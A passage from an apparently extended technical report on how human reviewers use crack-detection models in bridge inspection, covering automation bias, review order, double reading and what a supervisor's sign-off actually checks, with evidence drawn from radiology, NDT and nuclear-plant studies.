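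Checking improved detection but made sizing worse. The share of real indications that appeared in the report rose from 0.91 to 0.94, while the share of detected indications with the correct size fell from 0.94 to 0.86. Most of the wrong sizes in the checked reports were new, and 71% of the trainees changed at least one size that the software had right. The average report contained 7 errors before the check and 8.35 after it.

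Bertović suspects that many trainees misapplied the sizing rule or used the wrong spreadsheet cell. If so, sizing accuracy fell more because the procedure was difficult than because trainees distrusted the software, even though the result looks like disuse. Whatever the cause, a reviewer's correction can replace a good measurement with a bad one, which is another reason to keep both values in bridge records.

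The 54% is a poor guide to how often professional inspectors accept a model's mistakes, because the participants were trainees doing an unfamiliar task. About 18% of the entries they judged were wrong, and the first wrong one was among the first ten, so they had early warning that the software was unreliable. People might check less closely when a system rarely fails. The most serious weakness is that nobody did the task without the software's report, so the trainees might have overlooked the three missing indications anyway, perhaps because they were hard to see.

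Bertović suggests training because the written warning had no visible effect. In earlier experiments outside NDT, people checked an aid more thoroughly after experiencing its failures during training, but being told that it could fail was not enough. For bridge reviewers, this would mean practising on photographs where the model has missed real damage or marked a joint as damage. The examples should come from the model they will use, since another detector will fail in different places.

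### Searching a simulated bridge with imperfect help

The experiments closest to bridge inspection have used simulators. Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard (2020), in *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems*, showed 28 people a virtual-reality view of a bridge from a self-flying drone. The participants looked for targets of low, medium and high visibility. Depending on the trial, the software marked targets with a full box, only the corners of a box or an outline, or did not mark them. The marking was deliberately imperfect, with an average of 60% hits, 20% false alarms and 20% misses.

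People found more targets with boxes or corners than with no marks. The gain from outlines was not statistically significant, and neither was the reduction in misses for any type of mark. False alarms did not differ significantly between types of mark, but people made more of them when targets were highly visible than when they were faint. Van Dam and colleagues therefore advise using marks mainly when targets are hard to see or misses have serious consequences.

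People can find more targets in total with the software's help and still make omission errors, missing unmarked targets they would have found unaided. Suppose 100 targets are equally visible and people find 60 unaided. If the software marks 80, and people find 90% of those but only 30% of the other 20, the total rises to 78, but they find 6 of the unmarked targets instead of 12. To detect this, researchers have to count marked and unmarked targets separately. Van Dam and colleagues left one case, unmarked targets close to marked ones, for future work.

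Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, compared simulated drone inspections without AI and with an aid that was 80% accurate. They recorded participants' biometric data, eye movements and behaviour. Vigilance, the intensity of mental processing, and how people scanned the bridge were all related to performance, and in each condition some gaze patterns were associated with a higher chance of missing critical information. The result supports the idea that an aid changes the mental work of inspection, but it doesn't measure how many more or fewer cracks people find with one. The 80% figure can't be used to estimate this either, because the effect depends on the kind of error the aid makes. An aid that misses a fifth of the cracks can lead to omission errors, while one that adds false cracks can lead to commission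 errors or distrust.

In a related thesis, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance*, Dalilian (2024) trained neural networks to recognize when an inspector was likely to miss a crack, using brain activity, eye movements and use of the drone's controls. Such a monitor could prompt a tired reviewer to look again, although few owners are likely to ask inspectors to wear electrodes. Eye tracking alone would be more practical for desk review and could at least show which parts of a photograph nobody had looked at.

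### What radiologists do with a model's advice

Radiologists also search images for small abnormalities, and some experiments on them include a comparison with unaided readers, which Bertović's lacks. In one from 2004, which Bertović summarizes, Alberdi and colleagues asked experienced readers to assess 60 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of which contained a cancer. Some readers worked alone, while others had software that marked suspicious areas. On this set, the software marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 11 and missed the other 9. Readers with the software found significantly fewer of the 20 cancers that it mismarked or missed than readers without it. This is good evidence of omission errors, although software that fails on two-thirds of cancers is an extreme case.

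Wrong suggestions can also sway ratings. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each of the 40 cases came with an AI suggestion, 12 of them deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while the very experienced ones dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

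The closest equivalent on a British bridge form is the severity score, on which inspectors often disagree even without a model. When inspectors are unsure of a score, a suggested one could easily sway them. This gives owners more reason to worry about a model that fills in severity scores than about one that only draws boxes.

Roy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians inaccurate advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The clinicians' accuracy fell with both labels. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice, and a previous inspector's report could influence a reviewer much as a model's list could.

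A model's advice can make some reviewers worse even when the average result doesn't show it. Povyakalo and colleagues found that software marks raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. The same effect could do considerable harm in weld inspection, where only a few of FHWA's inspectors found any of the small cracks. If an aid made those few search less, the cracks they missed could outnumber the extra ones everyone else found. Owners who test a model with their own reviewers should look at the best reviewers' results separately.

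*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion about how much radiologists trust a model. The researchers recruited 227 professionals to read chest X-rays, with or without a model's probabilities for possible diseases, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Any errors in the probabilities were the model's own, not planted by the researchers. The reference diagnosis combined the assessments of five experienced chest specialists.

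The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their own probabilities towards the model's. Diagnoses improved when the model's predictions were very confident and got worse when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias, and mistakenly treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

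When reviewing photographs of concrete, it is easy to mistake the model's agreement for independent evidence. Suppose a reviewer sees a dark line on a girder and thinks it equally likely to be a crack or a stain. The model flags the line, and in tests it was four times as likely to flag a crack as a stain. If the flag were independent evidence, it would raise the chance of a crack from 50% to 80%. But the model may have reacted to the same darkness that caught the reviewer's eye. If it flags dark lines like this one equally often whether they are cracks or stains, the chance is still 50%. A close-up or a different kind of sensor would provide better evidence than the model's agreement about the same photograph.

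Radiologists trusted the model too little in the study by Agarwal and colleagues and too much in the one by Dratsch and colleagues. Both can be true, because an average over all cases includes many in which the model was right and the radiologist should have followed it more closely, while a wrong suggestion can still mislead the same person. Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the model alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the model's findings with their own judgement better. That would be hard to copy on a bridge where a person has to answer for the whole report, and where damage missed by a model working alone would go undiscovered.

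The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The nearest equivalents for someone reviewing a bridge from photographs are the previous report, the drawings and the position of each photograph. Giving reviewers this information could improve their reviews more than a small increase in the model's score would, although no one has yet compared the two for bridges.

### Whether expertise protects reviewers

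Many experiments on automation bias use people with no stake in the task, which may exaggerate the problem. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why some studies find automation bias and others do not. Five of the studies that found it recruited paid online workers, for example to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with expert knowledge, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their work. Another three gave experts familiar tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found little or no bias also gave experts familiar tasks.

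The pattern is plausible, because professionals know what a wrong answer looks like and have reasons to care. But it comes from a small number of studies, which also used different kinds of tasks. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict an uncertain future, whereas reviewers checking a photograph for a crack are judging what is already there. Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that searching images is tiring, and that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted.

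Experience does not fully protect reviewers. In Dratsch's experiment, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points among very experienced readers when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 60 among inexperienced ones. Bertović cites a study of professional pilots in which the more experienced tended to rely more on automated cues. Working conditions probably matter too. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute part of the online workers' bias to wanting to finish quickly, and a bridge reviewer with 1,800 candidates to get through may want the same.

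Bertović's trainees fall between these groups, since they belonged to the trade but were new to the task. Experienced reviewers would probably accept fewer than 54% of such errors. How many fewer is unknown, and finding out would require the same kind of experiment with working inspectors, a realistic error rate and a comparison group without the model.

### What a narrower search costs

The effect on the final list depends on three numbers. The first is the model's recall. The second is *d*, the chance that the reviewer recognizes and accepts real damage when the model flags it, as in the earlier rule for choosing a threshold. The third is *s*, the share of unflagged damage that the reviewer finds by searching. The reviewer and model together then find

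recall × *d* + (1 − recall) × *s*

If a bridge has 100 defects and a model with a recall of 0.80 flags 80 of them, a reviewer who accepts 95% of the flagged defects confirms 76. If the reviewer also searches the remaining concrete fully and finds 70% of the 20 unflagged defects, that adds 14, for a total of 90. If the reviewer instead looks mostly at the model's boxes and finds only 10% of the unflagged defects, the search adds 2, for a total of 78. The reviewer misses 12 more defects but makes no more mistakes on the model's candidates, so the record of accepted and rejected boxes would be the same in both cases.

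The loss is larger with a weaker model. In the table, *d* is always 95%, and a reviewer working without a model would find 70% of the damage.

| Model's recall | Found with a full search (*s* = 70%) | Found with a reduced search (*s* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 81% | 46% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 61% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 94% | 91% |

A reviewer who still searches fully would find more damage with any model in the table than without one. A reviewer who searches less would find more only if the model's recall is above about 0.71. The first row uses the recall that Bartczak and colleagues measured on single photographs at Merendree. A reviewer who relied on a model with that recall and stopped searching would find 46% of the damage, far less than with no model.

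These figures assume that the reviewer's unaided search would find 70%, but measured rates vary widely. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, an eye-tracking study of aircraft engine blades, lists earlier results of 52% for highway bridges, 68% for aircraft fuselages and 42% for cargo bays. When unaided inspectors find less, a model needs less recall to make up for the reduced search. If they find only 52%, it needs a recall above about 0.49.

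A full search might also find less than 70% of what the model missed. Faint or shadowed cracks are hard for both people and detectors to see, so the unflagged defects are likely to be harder to find than average. If the reviewer finds only 40% of them, the total in the first example is 84 instead of 90. The benefit of a full search is then smaller than the table shows, but a reviewer who skips it still misses defects that the search would have found.

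*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* describes its crack detector as a filter that shifts reviewers' attention from exhaustive search to checking what the model has flagged. The paper argues that this will reduce lapses, since the detector rarely missed a continuous crack in the test images. If recall is really that high, the last row of the table supports the approach, because reviewers who gave up the full search would miss only three more defects in every 100 and could save many hours. At a recall of 0.60, they would miss 24 more. An owner would have to know the recall on its own structures before accepting this trade-off.

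The review software can also prevent people from acting on what they find. Reviewers at Merendree could add a finding only as a note on an existing candidate, so *s* was close to zero for the list itself, however carefully they looked at the rest of the photograph. With *d* at 95%, the list would contain about 40% of the damage if the detector's recall were 0.42, and 91% if it were 0.96.

These totals exclude commission errors. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented detector with a recall of 0.80 also produced 40 false alarms. A reviewer who accepted half of them, about the share that Bertović's trainees accepted, would add 20 false findings to the 90 real ones. The resulting list would contain more real damage than an unaided inspector's, but almost one entry in five would be wrong.

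## Whether the reviewer should look before or after the model

Reviewers who search the whole photograph can find damage that the model missed, but boxes on the screen may discourage them from searching. Owners can influence this by choosing when the software shows the boxes. There are four main options:

- *Flags only.* The model searches the photographs, and the reviewer sees only the places it flagged.
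- *Shown together.* The reviewer opens each photograph with the boxes already on it and can also search the rest.
- *Person first.* The reviewer searches the unmarked photograph and records any damage. The software then shows the boxes, and the reviewer can revise the list.
- *Separate readings.* One person reviews with the model while another searches without it. They compare lists once both have finished, and a third person may settle the differences.

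Radiologists make a similar distinction. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* describes software for lung scans that can work as a "concurrent reader", showing its marks from the start, or as a "second reader", showing them after the radiologist has finished.

On the invented bridge with 100 defects, the model flags 80, the reviewer accepts 95% of those, and a person searching without the model finds 70% of all 100.

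| Viewing order | Defects found |
|---|---|
| Flags only | 76 |
| Shown together, reviewer searches little outside the boxes | 78 |
| Shown together, reviewer searches fully | 90 |
| Person first, reviewer accepts 95% of the real damage that only the model found | 93 |
| Person first, reviewer accepts 10% of it | 72 |
| Separate readings | 93 |

When the reviewer looks first, they find 70 defects alone, including 56 of the 80 that the model flagged. The model's boxes then show them the other 24. A reviewer who accepts nearly all of these ends up with 93, but one who sticks to the original list gains almost nothing. If two people review separately and only one uses the model, that person finds 78 even with little searching, and the other finds 15 of the remaining 22, which also makes 93.

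These totals assume that people and the model make independent mistakes. If a person finds only 40% of the damage the model missed, a full search with the boxes visible finds 84 defects, having the person look first finds up to 87, and separate readings find 88. All three still find more than the 76 found by checking flags only, but the gain shrinks from 14–17 defects to 8–12.

Reviewing only the model's flags takes the least time. At Merendree, the reviewer judged all the candidates in 4 hours. Searching the 1,282 drone photographs for 30 seconds each would have added almost 11 hours. Any order that includes a full search needs this extra time, and separate readings also require a second person and time to settle disagreements.

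### When people see only the flags

A reviewer who sees only flags can remove false alarms but cannot find what the model missed. The reviewer may also reject real damage among the flags, as happened in a factory test. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Assistance System for Visual Inspection of X-ray Scatter Grids*, seven trained testers checked ten images of scatter grids, a component of X-ray equipment. Searching without an algorithm's suggestions, they identified 20 critical defects. When they judged only the 214 areas the algorithm suggested, they confirmed 17 and rejected 197.

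The testers found 20 defects in their own search and 17 when they reviewed the algorithm's flags. Three of the 17 were new, which brought the total to 23. But the testers also rejected six flagged areas that they had called critical defects in their own search. These counts imply that the algorithm had flagged all 20 of the original defects. The paper suggests decision fatigue as a cause of the rejections. Some of the six may not have been real defects, since the testers' own judgements were the reference.

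Other developers want to show people even less. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of automation for inspecting carbon-fibre aircraft parts with ultrasound. At level 0, an operator analyses all the data by hand, and at level 4 a single model makes every decision. The team tested models for the three levels in between on two parts with 36 artificial defects.

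| Level | Who decides | Result on the 36 defects | Computing time per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator reviews all the data, with a model's suggestions | Depending on the model, 33 or 36 found, with 4 to 9 false alarms | 0.2 seconds to 6 minutes |
| 2 | Two models accept what they agree on, and the operator settles the rest | 33 accepted automatically, 14 areas left for the operator (3 defects and 11 false alarms) | 2 to 3 seconds |
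| 3 | A third model settles the disagreements, and the operator supervises | All 36 found, with no false alarms | 94 and 57 seconds |

By comparison, an operator typically needs about 40 minutes to analyse a part roughly twice the size, and at least another hour if it has defects. But Tunukovic and colleagues did not time operators on these parts or test how well they would use the suggestions. The computing times don't include the operator's work, which at level 1 still means looking at everything. At level 2, the operator could save a lot of time by checking 14 areas instead of two whole parts.

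Level 2 also carries the main risk of the flags-only order, because nobody sees a defect that both models miss. That did not happen here, since one model found all 36 defects. However, every defect was a plastic insert at least 5 mm across, and both models can miss defects of about 3 mm. The models also used different views of the data, one from above and one in cross-section, so they were more likely to make different mistakes. Two crack detectors using the same photograph would probably make more of the same mistakes.

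### The case for showing the model's findings first

*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* argues for running the model first on Japanese bridges, which inspectors must examine up close every five years. The bridges are ageing, and Japan expects to have fewer experienced inspectors. Under the framework, a model draws possible cracks on photographs of a concrete deck. The inspector uses the drawing to decide where to concentrate, then examines the deck up close, measures any cracks and assesses its condition. The model does not estimate crack width, so the inspector has no suggested width to follow.

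The argument for having the reviewer look after the model is that people and models tend to fail in different ways. In a long, repetitive search, people's attention lapses and they miss damage. A model set to flag anything doubtful produces false alarms, and dismissing a false alarm is easier than recovering from a miss. The argument holds only if the model misses little damage.

The developers had photographs from 28 places on eight bridges. They set aside six images for testing and trained the model on the rest, with a heavy penalty for missing crack pixels. They scored the model pixel by pixel, allowing a predicted crack to be 0.3 mm out of place. Recall ranged from 0.53 to 0.70 across the six images, and precision from 0.34 to 0.74. On the two images with efflorescence, which can look like cracks, recall was 0.53 and 0.55.

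These low figures are consistent with the paper's statement that the model rarely missed a continuous crack, because a crack drawn as a dashed line loses many pixels but can still lead the inspector to it. That statement is based on looking at the drawings, and the paper doesn't count how many cracks the model found or missed. The share of cracks found could therefore be well above the average pixel recall of 0.61, but without a count nobody can tell whether it exceeds 0.71, the level at which the invented reviewer who searches less breaks even. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the model could do worse on a new bridge.

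More importantly, the test measured only the model. No inspector used the drawings, so the claims that the drawings will reduce lapses and limit automation bias are still predictions. The developers plan field trials with working inspectors. The most useful trial would compare how many unmarked cracks inspectors find with and without the drawings.

### What changes when people answer first

Researchers in other fields have compared the two orders directly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw a model's output from the start, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing it.

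When the model flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who saw the flags from the start were accurate 96% of the time when the model was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the model was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% with the flags visible from the start and 90% with the radiologist answering first.

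Answering first did not take noticeably longer. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, though individuals varied a lot. One reason may be that the people who answered first paid little attention to the model afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Based on the published percentages, they accepted roughly one in ten of the flags they had not already agreed with. About half of the model's flags were false alarms, so they were right to reject many, and they may have accepted more than a tenth of the correct ones. Even so, the result suggests that a real reviewer could end up like the invented one with 72 defects. In a bridge inspection, the software could require the reviewer to decide on every flag that does not match one of their own findings.

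Two newer experiments found different effects, probably because the quality of the advice differed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases to diagnose with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case and the other group 688, which was not a significant difference. On its own, the AI scored at least as well as the doctors using it, so they had little to gain from resisting its advice.

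In the other experiment, half of the advice was deliberately misleading. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, asked trainee teachers in China to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the AI's advice was misleading, the odds of getting both right were 1.9 times as high for those who had answered before seeing it. When the advice was good, those who had answered first did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found a similar pattern when members of the public judged mock criminal cases. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy most when they saw it before making their own judgement.

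None of these comparisons used infrastructure inspectors. The simulated bridge inspection by Dalilian and Nembhard compared having AI with not having it, but did not vary the order. The experiments may also understate the value of looking first, because all of them asked participants specific questions. Even the veterinary radiologists had a list of 33 findings to consider. When the model had flagged nothing, the radiologists reported a finding about equally often in both orders (7% and 8%). A bridge reviewer has no such list, so if the software shows a box on one pier, nothing prompts the reviewer to consider the concrete next to it. Recording findings before seeing the model's output would require the reviewer to search that concrete too.

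Having the reviewer look before seeing the model's findings is most worth the extra hours where the model performs poorly or a miss is dangerous, such as on prestressed girders. Where tests on similar structures show that the model misses very little, showing the reviewer its boxes from the start saves time and probably causes few extra misses.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's supposedly independent opinion seemed to follow the doctor's answer when the doctor had entered one first. A vision-language model that reads the reviewer's notes could do the same. To get an independent opinion, the software should run the model before the reviewer starts and hide the output.

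### Answering first does not remove the bias

People can still give up a correct answer after committing to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young members of the public in nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

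In the easier rounds, where the correct answer was visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These trials include many in which the advice was correct. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

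The experiment did not involve inspection, and it tested only commission errors. All participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show how much answering first protected them. Some may have changed their answers even without the AI's influence, which the experiment can't rule out because nobody could revise an answer without receiving advice. The cadets' training might explain their lower rate, but they were also better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against the public's 52%.

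Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes trials in which participants already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch. It therefore does not show that people who answer first ignore nearly half of a model's correct findings.

Long use of a model may also weaken the independent judgement that the person-first order depends on. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images by whether dark or light cells were more common, and the AI gave wrong advice on one kind of image. People without AI misclassified 4% of those images, compared with 35% for people who used AI without a warning and 32% for those warned that it could be wrong. In a second phase, the rates were 6% for people who had never had AI, 24% for those who had used it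 without a warning and 15% for those who had been warned. A reviewer who has spent months with a detector that misses hairline cracks might likewise start to overlook them on unmarked photographs.

### Two people who do not see each other's work

Separate readings avoid some of these problems because a reviewer who has not seen the model's findings cannot be swayed by them. In routine breast screening, two radiologists usually read each set of images independently, and the programme has a procedure for settling disagreements. Doing the same for bridge inspections could catch both the model's misses and its false alarms. But *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, points out that settling disagreements can correct an AI's error only if the human readers do not make the same error. If a crack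 is too faint for the model and both human readers to detect, comparing their findings will not reveal it.

The readings also have to be separate. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologist was deliberately shown the first reader's marks, which came from either a person or an AI, and could confirm, dismiss or add to them. This design is useful for studying how the first reading influences the second, but the second reading is not independent, and neither is a review that starts from the model's boxes.

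The software can also reveal the model's results before a reviewer looks at the images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in German breast screening could see in their worklist whether the AI had classified an examination as normal. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. If reviewers are to read bridge photographs independently of the model, the software should hide the model's labels, file order and number of candidates, and assign the photographs instead of letting reviewers choose them.

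Two full readings of every bridge would be expensive, so owners could reserve them for parts where one missed defect could cause a collapse. They could also have the second person search only the photographs in which the model found nothing, but that person would then know the model's conclusion.

### Smaller changes to the interface

Owners who cannot afford a second reading may hope to reduce automation bias by changing the review screen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The evidence for individual changes to the screen is uneven.

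*Requiring a search of unflagged areas* addresses omission errors most directly. The software could divide each photograph into tiles and require the reviewer to mark every tile as searched. The scatter-grid test gives some indirect support, since the testers' own search found six critical defects that they rejected when judging flags. But people can mark a tile without looking at it. Requiring the search before the boxes appear is safer, because the reviewer cannot yet use them as a shortcut.

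*Hiding confidence scores* removes one influence on reviewers, but they still see the boxes. The veterinary radiologists saw a percentage for every finding, plus a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. Those who saw the output from the start reported 20% of findings that scored just below 60% and 48% of those just above. Such a large jump suggests that the triangle influenced them more than the number. Showing scores can also mislead. West Point cadets switched answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was "still undergoing testing", although right and wrong advice was assigned at random. Owners should probably hide scores until they have checked how often findings with each score turn out to be real.

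For measurements, a more promising option is to ask the reviewer a narrow question before showing the model's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but did not rise significantly when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance. On a bridge, the software could point to a crack and ask for its width before revealing the model's figure. This would take little extra time, because the reviewer would measure only cracks already on the list.

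Asking reviewers for a reason has weaker support. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how people relied on AI before and after the researchers added features to the interface. Visual explanations, feedback on people's confidence and a display of performance did not significantly improve how well people separated good advice from bad. The researchers think that reflective questions made people examine the AI's reasoning more critically. In bridge inspection, the effect could depend on which decisions need a reason. If only rejections need one, accepting a false alarm is quicker than rejecting it, so the software should require similar effort for both.

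*Limiting session length* makes sense if tired or hurried people check less, but the evidence is indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on the analysis of tissue samples, about 7% of cases showed automation bias in its purest form. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. The scatter-grid testers had only 214 areas to judge, compared with 1,813 at Merendree, yet even that many may have led them to reject real defects. Neither test shows how long a session should be. An owner could find out by shuffling the candidates and checking whether reviewers accept fewer of them late in a session than at the start.

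## What a supervisor's signature on the report checks

Once the reviewer has decided on every candidate, the report goes to a supervisor, who may have seen neither the structure nor most of the photographs. Whether the supervisor catches damage the reviewer missed depends on what the supervisor examines before signing.

### Who answers for a US bridge report

The US National Bridge Inspection Standards, in Subpart C of 23 CFR Part 650, assign two main roles. The *team leader* is in charge at the bridge and responsible for planning and performing the inspection and reporting the results. The *program manager* is in charge of the whole inspection programme, such as a state's, and must make sure it meets the standards.

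A state can delegate some functions to a city or county but remains responsible for them, according to FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards*. If a city fails to inspect its bridges properly, FHWA can take action against the state. Each state must also keep a registry of its certified inspectors, including their qualifications and any adverse action that may affect their standing. If a model misses a crack, the team leader is still responsible for the report and the state for the programme, because a model cannot hold either role.

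The standards also separate quality control from quality assurance. *Quality control* is meant to keep each inspection at or above a set level, as when a supervisor returns a report because a rating doesn't match the photographs. *Quality assurance* uses sampling and other measures to find out whether quality control is working across the programme. For example, a state might sample signed reports from all its teams and discover that supervisors hardly ever return one. The report's author can't carry out either kind of review, but the reviewer often doesn't need to visit the bridge.

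### From draft to final report in Texas

The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) has a particularly long approval process for underwater inspections and for nonredundant steel tension members, which are steel parts whose failure could bring down part of a bridge. When state employees do the inspection, TxDOT's *Quality Control* requires these steps:

1. The inspector writes the report and reviews it.
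2. A team leader reviews the documents independently and either returns the report or passes it on.
3. The engineer of record, who takes professional responsibility for the report, reviews it again, then signs and seals it.

TxDOT also reviews 10% of each inspector's reports every year. But it does not re-inspect these bridges unless the program manager asks, because the work requires specially trained people and equipment. Some of the most critical parts of a bridge are therefore not routinely examined a second time, even though the paperwork is reviewed several times. When a consultant inspects the bridge, state staff take part in inspecting at least one element in each package of work.

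For routine inspections by consultants, the department's district offices carry out three checks.

| Check | Minimum share of bridges | What the district does |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | 10% of every batch | Checks that the documents are complete and that photographs, comments and earlier ratings support the new ratings |
| Re-inspection | 5% | Sends its own team leader to inspect the bridge independently, within 90 days if practical |
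| Field review | 2% | Watches the team at work and checks its staffing, equipment and procedures, but not the accuracy of its ratings |

The reviewer in this process confirms that the evidence in the report supports the inspector's ratings and comments. TxDOT stresses that the reviewer is not "critiquing" them. A report with a clear photograph of every listed spall would pass the document review even if the inspector had overlooked a crack on the next beam.

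A re-inspection could reveal the crack, but TxDOT advises districts choosing bridges to re-inspect to favour those with critical findings, weight limits or low ratings. This makes sense for confirming serious damage. However, a bridge whose inspector missed damage may have good ratings and no critical findings. It could still be selected, because TxDOT's criteria also include new bridges and those that have had no quality control for two inspection cycles. An owner who wants to find missed damage should also choose some bridges at random.

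Another of the department's safeguards, which takes little extra work, is that a team leader should not inspect the same bridge twice in a row where possible. The next leader may notice what the last one overlooked, and the department can investigate large differences between their reports. The drawback is the wait for the next inspection, typically two years for the critical steel members and five years for underwater inspections.

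### What the signature can mean

The same signature can mean that the paperwork is complete, that the supervisor rechecked the listed findings, or that someone examined the structure independently.

| Meaning of the signature | What someone did before signing | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete paperwork | Checked that the required entries and photographs are present and consistent | Missing documents and unsupported ratings |
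| Rechecked findings | Looked again at the evidence for each finding | False alarms, wrong damage types and wrong measurements |
| Independent examination | Searched the structure or the unmarked photographs without seeing the first list | Errors in the findings and damage missing from the list |

Only an independent examination is a systematic search for misses. A paperwork check can still reveal signs of one, such as a lack of photographs of one end of a beam, or a crack that was in the last report but is missing from the new one without a repair. A supervisor rechecking a spall may happen to notice a crack beside it.

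Suppose the reviewer of the invented bridge with 100 defects searched little outside the model's boxes. The report lists 78 real defects and 20 false alarms. Every entry has a photograph and a severity score, so the paperwork passes. The supervisor then rechecks all 98 entries and removes 18 of the false alarms, but also 4 real defects. The corrected report has 76 entries, 74 of them real. Its precision rises from 80% to 97%, but the number of missed defects also rises, from 22 to 26.

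If a second person instead searched all the photographs and found 70% of the damage, they would find about 15 of the 22 missing defects, bringing the total to 93, or somewhat less if the missing defects were unusually hard to see. A search takes far longer than a recheck. At Merendree, rechecking the 66 findings for 8 seconds each would take 9 minutes, while searching all 1,282 drone photographs for 30 seconds each would take almost 11 hours. A supervisor with a deadline will probably choose the recheck, so the sign-off record should make clear that nobody did the search.

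### Damage that was already in the recorded data

Examiners at two US nuclear plants missed flaws that were visible in their ultrasonic data. Sanquist and Harrison (2021) describe both cases in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In an encoded examination, a motor moves the probe and the equipment records the signal along with the probe's position. Analysts interpret the recording afterwards, much as a bridge reviewer works through drone photographs. The missed flaws were human errors, and no machine-learning model was involved.

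In May 2013, a review of data from the Shearon Harris plant found a 0.26-inch (6.6 mm) indication that analysts had missed the year before. An analysis of the causes concluded that the indication was hard to detect and that the plant's operator could have done little to prevent the miss. An NRC inspection report noted that cramped quarters, noise, distraction and fatigue from long hours may have contributed. Both explanations could be true, since a tired analyst is especially likely to miss a faint signal.

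The error at the Palisades plant lasted much longer. In November 2018, a visual inspection found a leak in the head of the reactor vessel. A crack in one of the tubes passing through the head had been growing for 12 years. Analysts had seen its signal but attributed it to the shape of the tube's inner surface. Their training had focused on cracks that start on the outside, and they did not believe one could start on the inside. They also compared each examination only with the one before it, which obscured how much the crack had grown.

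Neither plant had an independent review of the data. Sanquist and Harrison recommend *double reading*, in which two analysts read the data separately. One of the companies whose staff they interviewed already does this routinely. They base the recommendation on medical imaging research and interviews with seven specialists, which do not show how many more flaws double reading would find in a reactor.

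Double reading might well have caught the Shearon Harris flaw if the second analyst had been rested and in a quieter room. It might not have helped at Palisades, where a second analyst with the same training could have made the same mistake. Comparing the results with all the earlier examinations would have been more useful there. Such a comparison also helps with a bridge crack that widens by 0.02 mm between inspections, because each change may be too small to measure reliably, but five of them add up to 0.1 mm.

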